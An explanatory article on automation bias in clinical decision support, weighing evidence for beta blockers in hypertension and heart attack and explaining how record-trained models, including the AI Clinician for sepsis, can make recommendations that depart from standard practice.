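# Automation Bias and Drug Recommendations That Contradict Clinical Judgment

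## When a beta blocker is standard treatment and when it is not

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. The simplest kind shows an alert when two drugs interact, and the newest kind is a language model that answers in ordinary sentences. Much of the advice concerns drugs, and some of it differs from what most doctors would do. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to a commission error, where a clinician acts on wrong advice from a machine, such as by prescribing a needless drug that the software suggested. It can also lead to an omission error, where a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, such as by overlooking a dangerous drug because no alert appeared.

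A hypothetical 62-year-old patient takes only amlodipine, a drug that widens the arteries, for high blood pressure, but the pressure is still above target. The patient's pulse is 72 beats a minute. The patient has no heart failure, arrhythmia, or ischemic heart disease, the condition in which narrowed coronary arteries supply the heart muscle with too little blood, causing angina and heart attacks. The clinic's software suggests adding a beta blocker, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure by blocking the action of adrenaline on beta receptors.

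Standard practice is the treatment that current guidelines recommend and most competent clinicians would choose for a patient with a given condition. Clinical judgment is the clinician's weighing of the facts about a particular patient, the evidence and the patient's wishes. The two usually agree, but they differ when a patient has a feature that the guideline does not account for. A suggestion that departs from standard practice may be right or wrong, so the clinician has to know the reasons for the standard.

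### What the drug does and who has a reason to take it

Adrenaline makes the heart beat faster and harder by attaching to beta receptors on its muscle cells. A beta blocker occupies those receptors. The heart then beats more slowly and with less force, so it needs less oxygen, and the longer pause between beats gives blood more time to flow through the coronary arteries (Castiello, Calvelli and colleagues, 2026, *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure*). This is why the drug relieves angina and why doctors associate it closely with ischemic heart disease.

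Beta blockers are a less obvious treatment for heart failure. Doctors at first considered them unsafe for these patients because they weaken the beat of a heart that already pumps poorly, and the first trials in heart failure came nearly 30 years after the drugs were discovered. In CIBIS-II, a trial of 2,647 people with severely weakened hearts, 11.8% of those on the beta blocker bisoprolol died over an average of 1.3 years, compared with 17.3% of those on placebo. The investigators started with 1.25 mg a day and worked up to 10 mg. According to Castiello and colleagues, constant exposure to adrenaline damages failing heart muscle, and shielding the muscle lets it recover over time. A computer program that had recommended a beta blocker for heart failure in the 1970s would have been right to contradict standard practice.

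Beta blockers have many indications, or conditions that give a reason to prescribe them. In *First-Line β-Blocker Use for Hypertension in the Veterans Health Administration*, Derington, Berchie and colleagues (2025) narrowed a list of more than 50 conditions to seven compelling indications: angina, a past heart attack, a past procedure to reopen or bypass coronary arteries, heart failure with a weak pump, atrial fibrillation or another arrhythmia, disease of the aorta, and chronic liver disease. They added migraine in a separate analysis. Beta blockers are also used for glaucoma and tremor. Another drug can also be the reason to prescribe one. The American *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation, and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025) advises pairing hydralazine or minoxidil with a beta blocker and a diuretic, because those two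 drugs widen the arteries so abruptly that the heart races.

The absence of ischemic heart disease removes several reasons for prescribing a beta blocker, but not all of them, so a clinician who rejects the suggestion on that ground alone has not finished checking. For example, Patient.info's *Hypertension treatment*, a British reference page, lists a beta blocker as an option for people with high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation who need a slower heart rate. If the patient had frequent migraines that nobody had entered in the record, a beta blocker might both lower blood pressure and help prevent the migraines.

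Whether a beta blocker is appropriate for heart failure depends partly on which type the patient has. Some hearts pump weakly, while others pump with normal strength but fill poorly. Doctors distinguish the two by ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves it with each beat. Beta blockers prolong life in patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. For patients with a fraction of 50% or more, Jones and colleagues advise against using the drug for blood pressure, because it slows the heart, and restrict it to those with another reason to take it, such as an arrhythmia. Software that recommends a beta blocker for heart failure without checking the ejection fraction would make the wrong recommendation for some of these patients.

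Suppose from here on that the clinician has asked, and that the invented patient has none of these conditions.

### What the guidelines recommend

Jones and colleagues recommend four classes of drug as first choices for high blood pressure: thiazide-type diuretics, long-acting calcium channel blockers of the amlodipine type, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers. (The last two both act on a hormone system that raises blood pressure, and doctors do not combine them.) They reserve beta blockers for people with compelling indications, saying that the drugs prevent fewer strokes and have worse side effects. In their table of drugs, they advise against a beta blocker as first-line treatment unless the patient has ischemic heart disease or heart failure.

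British guidance supports the same conclusion. NICE sets treatment standards for the health service in England, and the summary of its guideline *Hypertension in adults* recommends starting a 62-year-old patient without diabetes on a calcium channel blocker. Step 2 adds an ACE inhibitor, an angiotensin receptor blocker or a thiazide-like diuretic, and step 3 combines three classes. Before step 4, the clinician confirms that the blood pressure is truly resistant to treatment and asks whether the patient takes the pills. A beta blocker is then one option if blood potassium is above 4.5 mmol/l. At or below that level, the choice is low-dose spironolactone, a diuretic that retains potassium. The invented patient is at step 1, so the software has skipped steps 2 and 3.

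Europe's two guidelines on high blood pressure differ. One is the European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure and hypertension* (McEvoy, McCarthy and colleagues, 2024). According to PCRonline's *A review of the 2024 ESC Guidelines on elevated blood pressure*, the guideline allows beta blockers at any step of treatment if the patient has a compelling indication, such as angina or heart failure with a low ejection fraction. Otherwise, they are for patients who cannot take the other drug classes. Practice Nurse, a British professional journal, reports the society's reasons, which match the American ones: beta blockers protect less against stroke, and more patients stop taking them because of side effects.

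The European Society of Hypertension disagrees, and its 2018 and 2023 guidelines support beta blockers as a first-line choice even in uncomplicated high blood pressure because they lower blood pressure and prevent cardiovascular disease better than placebo. In *Rationale for the inclusion of β-blockers among major antihypertensive drugs*, Mancia (2024) responds to the objection about stroke by arguing that other major drug classes also protect better against some events than others, for reasons that are not fully understood. Since a doctor cannot know in advance which event a patient will suffer, he argues, the choice should depend on a drug's overall benefit rather than its weaker protection against one kind of event.

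The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds. *European Hypertension Guidelines*, a 2026 comparison, shows that both societies recommend starting most patients on two drugs from the same three groups: drugs acting on the hormone system, calcium channel blockers and thiazide-type diuretics. A doctor who follows the European Society of Hypertension would normally add an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker to this patient's amlodipine. That doctor could still defend a beta blocker by citing the society's list of major drugs, but an American colleague could not use the American guideline in the same way. Whether a suggestion is non-standard therefore depends partly on which guideline the clinic follows.

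### The trials behind the advice

Comparisons of beta blockers with other blood pressure drugs influenced most guideline authors, and much of that evidence comes from studies of one drug, atenolol. The best-known trial is LIFE, which Dahlöf and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2002. They enrolled 9,193 people aged 55 to 80 with high blood pressure and signs of a thickened left ventricle on the electrocardiogram, and randomly assigned them to atenolol or losartan, an angiotensin receptor blocker. Blood pressure fell by nearly the same amount in both groups. Over almost five years, 13% of the atenolol group died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 11% of the losartan group. The hazard ratio for losartan, which compares the rate of events in the two groups, was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.98). Stroke accounted for most of the difference,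 occurring in 7% of the atenolol group and 5% of the losartan group (hazard ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.89). The groups did not differ clearly in heart attacks.

LIFE enrolled only people with thickened hearts and compared one beta blocker with one other drug. The Cochrane review *Beta-blockers for hypertension*, which Wiysonge and colleagues updated in 2017, includes 13 trials and about 91,000 participants. Compared with placebo or no treatment, beta blockers lowered the risk of stroke by about a fifth (relative risk 0.80, 0.66 to 0.96) and made no difference to deaths (0.99, 0.88 to 1.11). Patients taking beta blockers had more strokes than those taking calcium channel blockers (1.24, 1.11 to 1.40). A beta blocker is therefore better than no treatment for high blood pressure but worse than the usual alternatives. About three quarters of the beta blocker patients in those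 trials took atenolol.

Age seems to matter too, and the invented patient is in the older group, for whom beta blockers seem to work less well. *Effectiveness and safety of beta blockers in the management of hypertension* (Vögele, Johansson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the evidence for people over 65 and drew heavily on a 2006 Canadian meta-analysis by Khan and a colleague. The meta-analysis pooled 21 trials with 145,811 patients and grouped the trials by the participants' average age. In the trials of younger people, beta blockers did as well as other drugs on a combined count of deaths, heart attacks and strokes (relative risk 0.97, 0.88 to 1.07). In the trials with an average age of 60 or more, they did slightly worse (1.06, 1.01 to 1.10), and the risk of nonfatal stroke was 18% higher.

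That result bears on Mancia's argument. If fewer events of other kinds offset the extra strokes on beta blockers, the combined count would be the same. In the older group it was 6% higher with beta blockers. About 9% of those patients had an event, so the increase is roughly half a percentage point over the length of the trials. Averaged over people like the invented patient, a needless beta blocker does harm, but too little for any one doctor to notice from the patients in one practice.

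Vögele and colleagues did their review to write rules for PRIMA-eDS, a decision support tool that advises on medicines for older people who take many of them. Their rule is to stop the beta blocker or change it for another drug unless the patient has another indication, which is the opposite of the suggestion in the invented case. They graded the recommendation as strong but the evidence as low-quality, mainly because few of the trials had focused on older people. None of the included studies measured quality of life, hospital admissions or side effects as outcomes. Two pieces of software could give opposite advice about the same patient, and a clinician deciding which to believe would end up reading these same trials.

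Derington and colleagues examined 3.1 million American veterans who began treatment for high blood pressure between 2000 and 2022. Of the 774,821 who started on a beta blocker, alone or with another drug, 88% had no compelling indication. That share fell from 92% in the first years to 82% in the last, long after American guidelines had demoted the drug. Standard practice is better measured by the share of veterans without a compelling indication who started on a beta blocker, which was 27% in 2000 to 2005 and 19% in 2018 to 2022. By that measure, most clinicians follow the guideline, but a large minority does not. Some of that minority probably had a reason the researchers could not see, since the study relied on diagnosis codes and left migraine out of the main count. Propranolol, which doctors often use for migraine and tremor, rose from 3% to 10% of the beta blocker prescriptions without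 a compelling indication, which is consistent with this but too small a share to explain most of them.

Atenolol's share of the same prescriptions fell from half to 12%, and metoprolol became the most common, at 59%. Most of the trial evidence against beta blockers for blood pressure therefore concerns a drug that these doctors now seldom start. Metoprolol or a newer agent such as nebivolol may do better against stroke, but it would take a trial to show this. The question hardly matters for the invented patient, because other drug classes have already been shown to work.

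### How the drug can do harm

A beta blocker is meant to slow the heart, but it can slow it too much. The invented patient's pulse of 72 beats a minute leaves some room, but certain other drugs increase the risk. Jones and colleagues warn against routinely combining a beta blocker with diltiazem or verapamil, calcium channel blockers that also slow the heart, because the combination can block the electrical signal between the heart's chambers. Amlodipine, another calcium channel blocker, does not have this effect. Some common drugs, including the antidepressants fluoxetine and paroxetine, slow the breakdown of metoprolol, carvedilol and bisoprolol, so that an ordinary dose acts like a larger one. A clinician who approves the suggestion without seeing the medication list can miss these interactions.

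Patients taking beta blockers often complain of fatigue, and clinicians take this seriously, but the best recent evidence is less worrying than the drug's reputation. REDUCE-AMI, a trial of 5,020 people who had had heart attacks, used questionnaires at about two months and about a year and found no difference in quality of life between patients who took a beta blocker and those who did not. In ABYSS, a French trial, patients who stopped the drug after years of use did not feel better on average. Some patients may still feel exhausted despite these average results, and both trials studied only people who had had a heart attack.

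Beta blockers require more care in people with asthma. Adrenaline keeps the airways open by acting on beta receptors in the muscle around them, so a drug that blocks these receptors throughout the body, such as propranolol, can set off an attack. Jones and colleagues advise people with reactive airways to avoid such drugs, and prefer the kinds that act mainly on the heart if a patient with airway disease must have a beta blocker. In people who take insulin or other drugs that lower blood sugar, a beta blocker can also hide the warning signs of dangerously low blood sugar. It reduces the pounding heart and shaking that adrenaline causes, but sweating usually remains, and patients can learn to watch for it.

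Stopping a beta blocker suddenly also carries a risk. During treatment the body can respond to the blockade by making more beta receptors, which leaves the heart unusually sensitive to adrenaline if the drug is withdrawn overnight. This can cause a racing pulse, a jump in blood pressure and, in someone with narrowed arteries, angina or a heart attack. Jones and colleagues warn against stopping abruptly for every group of beta blockers in their table. It is less certain how often this rebound causes serious harm. A later analysis of the REBOOT trial found no excess of heart problems in patients who had been taking a beta blocker before a heart attack and then stopped. Even so, a clinician who discovers that the prescription was a mistake should reduce the dose gradually, which means the patient keeps taking an unneeded drug for some time.

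The clearest evidence of harm comes from surgery. In the POISE trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2008, Devereaux and colleagues studied 8,351 people who were about to have non-cardiac surgery, had or were at risk of arterial disease, and were not already taking a beta blocker. Half received slow-release metoprolol, starting two to four hours before the operation and continuing for 30 days, and half received placebo. Fewer patients had a heart attack on metoprolol than on placebo (4.2% against 5.7%; hazard ratio 0.73, 0.60 to 0.89), but more died (3.1% against 2.3%; 1.33, 1.03 to 1.74) and more had a stroke (1.0% against 0.5%; 2.17, 1.26 to 3.74). For every thousand patients treated, the drug prevented about 15 heart attacks and caused about 8 additional deaths and 5 additional strokes.

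It would be a mistake to apply those figures to the invented patient, because patients in POISE received 100 mg before surgery and moved to 200 mg a day almost at once. Jones and colleagues list a range of 50 to 200 mg a day for this form of metoprolol in high blood pressure. Surgery also brings blood loss, pain and infection, and a patient whose blood pressure is dropping needs the heart to speed up, which the drug prevents. COMMIT, a trial of 45,852 people in the first hours of a heart attack, points to the same mechanism. Early metoprolol by injection left the death rate unchanged, at 7.7% against 7.8%, and caused more cases of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood to keep the organs alive. Suddenly giving high doses to unstable people is dangerous, but a low dose carries much less risk for a stable person in a clinic. POISE does show that a beta blocker can improve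 the outcome doctors are watching and still worsen survival, so a plausible mechanism and a better result on one measure are not enough to justify an unusual suggestion.

### Standard practice moves

In the United States, beta blockers were a first choice for high blood pressure until 2014, when the national committee on high blood pressure ranked them below the other drug classes. Suggesting one for the hypothetical patient would have seemed ordinary in 2005, even though it seems odd today.

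The treatment of heart attacks is now going through a similar change. The case for giving everyone a beta blocker after a heart attack dates from the early 1980s. In a Norwegian trial of timolol, 13.3% of treated patients died, compared with 21.9% on placebo. In an American trial of propranolol, 7.2% of treated patients died, compared with 9.8% on placebo. Doctors came to prescribe the drugs almost automatically. *β-Blockers and Mortality After Acute Myocardial Infarction in Patients Without Heart Failure* (Dondo, Hall and colleagues, 2017) covers 179,810 people in England and Wales who survived a first heart attack without heart failure between 2007 and 2013. Of these, 95% went home on a beta blocker.

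Cardiologists now reopen the blocked artery within hours, and many patients keep a heart that pumps normally. A pooled analysis of 16 trials and 102,003 patients, cited by Castiello and colleagues, found that beta blockers reduced deaths by 14% in trials from before this practice and had no clear effect in later ones. Dondo and colleagues also found no difference in one-year survival between patients who received the drug and the few who did not, after accounting for the fact that the untreated patients were older and sicker.

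Two large trials in 2025 tested beta blockers after a heart attack in people with an ejection fraction of at least 40%, and their results partly differ. In REBOOT, with 8,505 patients, those on a beta blocker were no less likely to die, have another heart attack or be admitted for heart failure over almost four years (hazard ratio 1.04, 0.89 to 1.22). In BETAMI-DANBLOCK, a Norwegian and Danish trial with 5,574 patients, 14.2% of those on the drug had an event in the combined outcome, compared with 16.3% of those not on it (hazard ratio 0.85, 0.75 to 0.98). The difference was mainly due to fewer repeat heart attacks among patients on the drug. This outcome also included strokes, serious arrhythmias and procedures to reopen arteries, so the two trials did not measure quite the same thing.

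The investigators pooled their patients with those of similar trials, which helped explain the split. Among 1,885 people with an ejection fraction of 40% to 49%, a beta blocker lowered the combined rate of death, heart attack and heart failure from 14% to 11% (0.75, 0.58 to 0.97). Among 17,801 people with a fraction of 50% or more, it made no difference (8.1% with the drug, 8.3% without). REBOOT had raised a concern that the drug harmed women, but the pooled data did not support it.

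Deciding whether to stop a beta blocker that a patient has taken for years is different from deciding whether to start one. The ABYSS trial of 3,698 patients could not establish that stopping was safe. Among those who stopped, 23.8% died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized for a heart problem, compared with 21.1% of those who continued. Hospital admissions accounted for most of the difference, and rates of death and heart attack did not clearly differ between the groups.

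Official guidelines do not yet fully reflect the trial evidence. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a review from September 2026, still gives the European Society of Cardiology's 2023 recommendations as the European position. These firmly recommend beta blockers for patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less and more weakly recommend routine use for everyone above that. The 2025 American blood pressure guideline only describes the evidence as conflicting on use beyond a year in people with ischemic heart disease and a normal ejection fraction. Software that advised against starting a beta blocker after a heart attack in a patient with a normal ejection fraction would currently contradict the European recommendation, but data from nearly 18,000 trial patients would support its advice.

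## How models trained on patient records come to recommend unusual drugs

The trials behind the guidelines assigned drugs to patients at random. Hospitals hold far more data in their records of what doctors prescribed and how the patients fared. Researchers can train a model on those records to predict which drug will work best for a particular patient. Unless they build a guideline into it, the model can recommend drugs outside standard practice. The problem is that the records contain only some of the doctors' reasons for prescribing each drug.

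### From 42,752 patients to one suggestion

Hu, Huerta and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized hypertension treatment recommendations by a data-driven model*, used the records of 42,752 patients at Boston Medical Center from 2012 to 2020. All had high blood pressure or readings in that range and took at least one cardiovascular drug. The researchers divided each patient's history into 90-day periods and described each by 144 features, including age, past blood pressures, diagnoses, laboratory results, smoking and unmet needs such as food or housing. The model predicted the patient's average systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, 90 to 180 days later.

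The model chooses among seven classes of drug: the four that American guidelines recommend first, plus beta blockers, loop diuretics (which are stronger than thiazides) and the group that includes spironolactone. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each class, using only the periods when patients took drugs in that class. Each regression predicts later blood pressure as a weighted sum of the features. They chose a type of regression that limits the influence of typing errors and other extreme values.

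The regression does not make the final prediction. Its weights serve to find past patients who resemble the new one. If the new patient has features x₁, x₂ and so on, a past patient has features z₁, z₂ and so on, and the regression weights are β₁, β₂ and so on, the distance between the two patients is

√[ (x₁ − z₁)²β₁² + (x₂ − z₂)²β₂² + … ]

A feature with a large weight therefore strongly affects which patients count as similar. Suppose the regression for beta blockers gives a weight of 0.6 to each mmHg of current blood pressure and 1.5 to a diagnosis of heart disease. One past patient differs from the 62-year-old in the invented case by 2 mmHg and by having heart disease, so the distance between them is √(1.2² + 1.5²), or 1.9. Another past patient also has no heart disease but differs by 5 mmHg, a distance of 3.0, so the method picks the patient with heart disease as the closer match. These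 weights are made up, but current blood pressure did have by far the largest weight in the Boston model. A weight measures how well a feature predicts blood pressure, and the reason for a prescription may predict it poorly.

Once the program has found the nearest past patients on a given class of drug, it averages their later blood pressures to predict the new patient's pressure on that class. It does the same for the other classes and then turns the predictions into probabilities. If ŷ is the predicted pressure on a drug, the probability of recommending the drug is proportional to exp(−ξŷ), where ξ is a number the researchers set. Suppose the predictions are 130 mmHg on a thiazide, 134 on a calcium channel blocker and 135 on a beta blocker. Only the differences between predictions matter, so with ξ at 0.2 the three terms are in the ratio 1 to 0.45 to 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives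 probabilities of about 55%, 25% and 20%.

| Drug class | Predicted pressure (mmHg) | ξ = 0.05 | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiazide | 130 | 38% | 55% | 82% |
| Calcium channel blocker | 134 | 32% | 25% | 11% |
| Beta blocker | 135 | 30% | 20% | 7% |

Hu and colleagues are too generous in saying that one can read these probabilities as confidence levels, or as the likelihood that a drug will give the lowest pressure. Across the table's columns, changing a setting lowers the beta blocker's probability from 30% to 7%, even though the predictions stay the same. The formula also ignores how much the similar patients differed among themselves, so a prediction from a group that all responded alike can yield the same percentage as one from a group whose responses varied widely. A clinician cannot tell from "20%" on a screen how the setting affected it or how much the patients' responses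 varied.

The probabilities are useful because predictions contain errors, and showing several drugs keeps a difference of 1 mmHg from hiding a good alternative. But if the software picks one drug at random using these probabilities, it will suggest a beta blocker for one in five patients with the predictions above, even though the model predicts a worse result from it. Of the ways an unusual suggestion can arise, this is probably the hardest to guess for someone who can't see how the software works.

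The researchers added some safeguards. The program keeps the current prescription unless the predicted improvement passes a threshold, and a few rules from guidelines and local clinicians override the calculation. One rule excludes beta blockers if the pulse is below 60, and another favors them in heart failure when the heart pumps weakly. No rule requires an indication before the program can suggest a beta blocker, so the rules would allow one for the invented patient, whose pulse is 72.

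### What the Boston results can support

The model's choices had a predicted average fall of 14.2 mmHg, compared with an actual fall of 8.4 mmHg under the doctors' treatment. Nobody observed the larger fall, because no patient took a drug on the model's recommendation. The model's choice matched the doctor's in only 29% of cases. For the rest, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened, and they say their results still need testing in a clinical trial.

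Choosing the lowest of several predictions can itself create an apparent gain. Suppose seven drugs were equally good for a patient and each prediction was typically off by 4 mmHg, independently and in either direction. The lowest of the seven predictions would be about 5.4 mmHg below the true value on average. The reported gap between the model and the doctors was 5.9 mmHg. Some of it may be real, but a gap of that size could appear without any benefit to patients.

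Clinicians at the hospital also reviewed 350 randomly chosen recommendations from the model and judged 307 (88%) clinically reasonable. Of the other 43, 19 failed because the model could recommend only one drug and the patient was taking a combination. The remaining 24 involved drugs that patients may take for another reason, such as a beta blocker for an arrhythmia, or contraindications that the model had missed. If a drug works only moderately well for blood pressure but also controls the patient's heart rhythm, a model that scores it on blood pressure alone will readily replace it. This is the reverse of the invented case, and more dangerous, because stopping a beta blocker suddenly can be harmful.

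The model differed from the treating doctor about 70% of the time, yet clinicians objected to only about 12% of the sample. Most of the disagreements were therefore between choices that a competent doctor could defend, and a suggestion can differ from what the patient's own doctor prescribed and still be standard. The paper calls this modest check a "sanity check", and a recommendation can pass it without being the best choice or even better than the doctor's.

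Most guidelines rank beta blockers low mainly because of extra strokes, like those that patients on atenolol had in the LIFE trial. A model that scores drugs by later blood pressure cannot detect those strokes, no matter how many records it has or how accurately it predicts blood pressure.

### Why the records mislead

Doctors often prescribe a beta blocker for a reason that also affects how the patient fares. This distorts the link between drug and outcome in the records, a problem called confounding by indication, and a model trained on them can make a wrong recommendation even when every entry is correct.

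Suppose that 80% of the patients on beta blockers in a hospital's records have ischemic heart disease. They see their doctors often, someone keeps adjusting their other drugs, and their pressure falls by 16 mmHg. The other 20% have no heart disease and receive ordinary care, and their pressure falls by 8 mmHg. If the data contain no entry for heart disease, a model can only calculate the average:

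0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 8 = 14.4 mmHg

Patients on a thiazide improve by an average of 11 mmHg, with or without heart disease. Patients on the beta blocker improve by an average of 14.4 mmHg, so the model ranks it first by 3.4 mmHg. But the hypothetical patient has no heart disease, and the average improvement for such patients on the beta blocker is 8 mmHg, which is 3 mmHg less than on the thiazide. Ten times as many records would make the 14.4 estimate more precise but would not correct the ranking.

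Whether this produces a wrong ranking depends on the mix of patients. With these invented figures, the model wrongly ranks the beta blocker above the thiazide only if more than 37.5% of patients on beta blockers have heart disease. Among the veterans whom Derington and colleagues studied, only 12% of those starting a beta blocker had any compelling indication on record. If that 12% improved by 16 mmHg and the others by 8, the average would be about 9 mmHg, and the model would correctly rank the thiazide first. The same program could therefore give poor advice if trained on a heart hospital's records but sound advice if trained on a general clinic's.

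Something similar may explain an odd result in the Boston study. For patients already on several blood pressure drugs, the model predicted that blood pressure would fall by 14.3 mmHg on one drug, but it actually fell by 8.1 mmHg on the combination. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors could stop more drugs than they do. They may be right about some older patients, who can be overtreated. But stopping a drug does not usually lower blood pressure, and doctors add drugs when pressure is hard to control. The patients who did well on one drug seem more likely to have had a milder condition, in ways that the 144 features did not fully describe.

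The obvious remedy is to give the model the missing facts. Herzog, Ber and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Deep Neural Network-Based Model for First-Line Hypertension Management*, tried this at the Mayo Clinic with the company K Health. They trained a neural network on 16,917 patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure and tested it on another 1,000. They counted a treatment as successful if it controlled blood pressure for a year without moderate or severe side effects. As an example of the problem, they note that low doses usually succeed in patient records because doctors give them to people with mild hypertension, so a model that didn't account for this would recommend low doses to everyone.

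Their inputs include ischemic heart disease, arrhythmia, heart failure and asthma, so the model can compare like with like on the facts that matter most for beta blockers. To read cause and effect from such a comparison, one has to make three assumptions:

- Positivity: doctors gave each of the treatments under comparison to at least some patients of the same kind. If no doctor ever gives propranolol to people with severe asthma, the records contain nothing about how they would do on it. Herzog and colleagues filter out most such cases with a confidence threshold.
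- Exchangeability: among patients with the same recorded facts, those who took one drug would have done as well on another as the patients who actually took it. This fails if doctors acted on something that the data leave out.
- Consistency: a treatment means the same thing for everyone who receives it, so the model works with particular drugs and doses before it combines them into classes.

Herzog and colleagues say they met the condition of exchangeability by including every feature that may be associated with the choice of treatment, but their list is too short to support that claim. It consists of age, sex, race, blood pressure, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and seven conditions. It omits migraine, tremor and liver disease, which are all reasons to prescribe a beta blocker, and a doctor's impression that a patient is frail or anxious. In the raw data, 31% of patients who started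 on a beta blocker met the definition of success, compared with 39% on an ACE inhibitor. Confounding can make a drug look better or worse than it is, and here it would make beta blockers look worse if the patients who took them were harder to treat.

The network's first choice of drug class agreed with the 2014 American guideline in 95.7% of the test cases, while doctors had followed the guideline in 77.9%. Two other models that the researchers tried on the same patients departed from the guideline more often than the network did. A plain statistical model did so in 11.5% of cases, and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, in 15%. Because the patients were the same, much of the difference in unusual suggestions must come from the method. Agreement with a guideline is a strange test for a model meant to improve on it, since a model that always agreed would add nothing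 about the choice of class. The network's other results were modest. When it predicted that the prescribed treatment would succeed, it was right 52% of the time, and about 34% of all the treatments succeeded.

Another approach is to rank drugs using patient records, then apply written rules to exclude unsuitable ones. *A drug recommender system for the treatment of hypertension* (Mai, Voigt and colleagues, 2023) describes such a program, built with data from 298 patients in seven German general practices. It finds past patients of the same sex and similar age and body mass index, then ranks the drugs by how often doctors chose them or how often patients reached their target blood pressure. It does not consider heart disease when judging similarity. The program then checks each drug for contraindications listed in a guideline and in the drug's official information. It marks absolute contraindications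 in red and relative ones in yellow, and can hide the affected drugs. On 23 invented patients, these rules brought its advice closer to that of five specialist physicians. However, the absence of a contraindication is not a reason to prescribe a drug. A beta blocker could pass through the filter unmarked for a patient with healthy lungs, a normal pulse and no heart disease.

### Learning a series of decisions

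Many treatments involve a series of decisions, each of which depends on how the patient responded to the last. Reinforcement learning trains a program to make such a series of decisions. The program usually learns by trial and error, as when it plays a game against itself millions of times, but this would be unethical with patients. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the program on past records, without trying its decisions on anyone.

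The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat the resulting drop in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. The researchers developed the program on 17,083 intensive care admissions and tested it on 79,073 more from 128 hospitals.

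They divided each stay into periods of four hours and sorted the patients' measurements in each period into one of 750 groups, or states. An action was one of 25 combinations, made up of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not. From the records, the researchers counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action. The value of an action a in a state s is then the average value of the states s′ that may follow, weighted by how likely they are:

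Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Suppose a usual dose leads 60% of the time to a state worth 70 points and 40% of the time to one worth 10. The dose's value is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10, or 46. The program picks the action with the highest value in every state, recalculates what each state is worth under the new choices, and repeats both steps until the choices stop changing.

Value estimates for rare actions are unreliable. Suppose a very high dose leads to the better state only half the time, giving it a true value of 40, and doctors gave it to just four patients in this state. There is a one in 16 chance that all four improved, in which case the dose gets a value of 70 and beats the usual treatment. With 750 states and 25 actions, the program must estimate values for 18,750 combinations. The training records contained roughly 200,000 decisions, or about ten per combination, but doctors mostly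 use a few familiar doses, so many combinations have far fewer. Some of these will look excellent by chance, and a program that searches for the highest value will select them.

The sickest patients are the most likely to get unusual recommendations. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), a study of sepsis treatment, summarizes an earlier warning that models assign low values to common treatments for severely ill patients, because many of them die whatever their doctors do. A rare treatment with a high but unreliable value can then rank first. Doctors would see unusual and possibly dangerous suggestions for the patients least able to survive a mistake.

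Komorowski and colleagues knew of the problem and let the program choose only among actions that doctors took relatively often. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the suggested action more than 5% of the time. They offer this as reassurance, and it does rule out the most extreme suggestions. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, the program recommended an action that doctors had taken at most 5% of the time.

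### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The developers estimated the average value of the doctors' decisions at 57 points and the program's at 85, on the scale from minus 100 to 100. The program had not treated anyone, so they estimated its score from the doctors' patients, giving more weight to those whose treatment resembled what the program would have chosen. If doctors gave the program's preferred dose to half the patients in a similar condition, those patients count double, to stand in for the others, who count for almost nothing.

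The estimate becomes unreliable over a whole stay, which lasted about 14 periods in the data. If the doctors and the program agreed half the time at each step, their choices would match throughout only one stay in 16,384, and that stay would have to represent all the others. Actual agreement varied from one patient state to another, but the estimate still depends on a minority of patients.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, in the published results, a policy of giving nobody any fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment in most of the 500 versions of the model. They argued that the scoring left out the hardest cases, in which a patient died despite good care, whenever the model would have treated the patient differently from the doctors. A model could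 then score well by avoiding the treatments that very sick people receive.

The developers answered that the scoring had discarded every patient who received any drug, leaving only the healthiest to represent the policy of no treatment. They said their own program could not have scored well in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors had given. The second point is a good one, but in making the first, the developers conceded that the method can rank an absurd policy above real doctors, which makes its rankings of other departures from practice hard to trust. They also showed that their model, when it simulated the doctors' decisions, predicted a death rate of 22.47% against an actual 22.5%. This impressive match tests the model only on treatments that doctors chose, whereas the dispute was about other treatments.

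Jeter and colleagues also trained their own program with similar methods. In one patient, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the program suggested no treatment. The original program's developers objected that Jeter's group had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both kinds of drug, and that one unusual patient proves nothing. They were right to object, because the example shows how such a program can fail but not how often the original did.

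The criticism of the four-hour periods explains how a specific wrong suggestion could arise. A patient's blood pressure may collapse and a doctor may restore it with a vasopressor, all within one period. The summary of that period can then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor. From enough such entries, a program could learn to recommend vasopressors for patients whose pressure is normal. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

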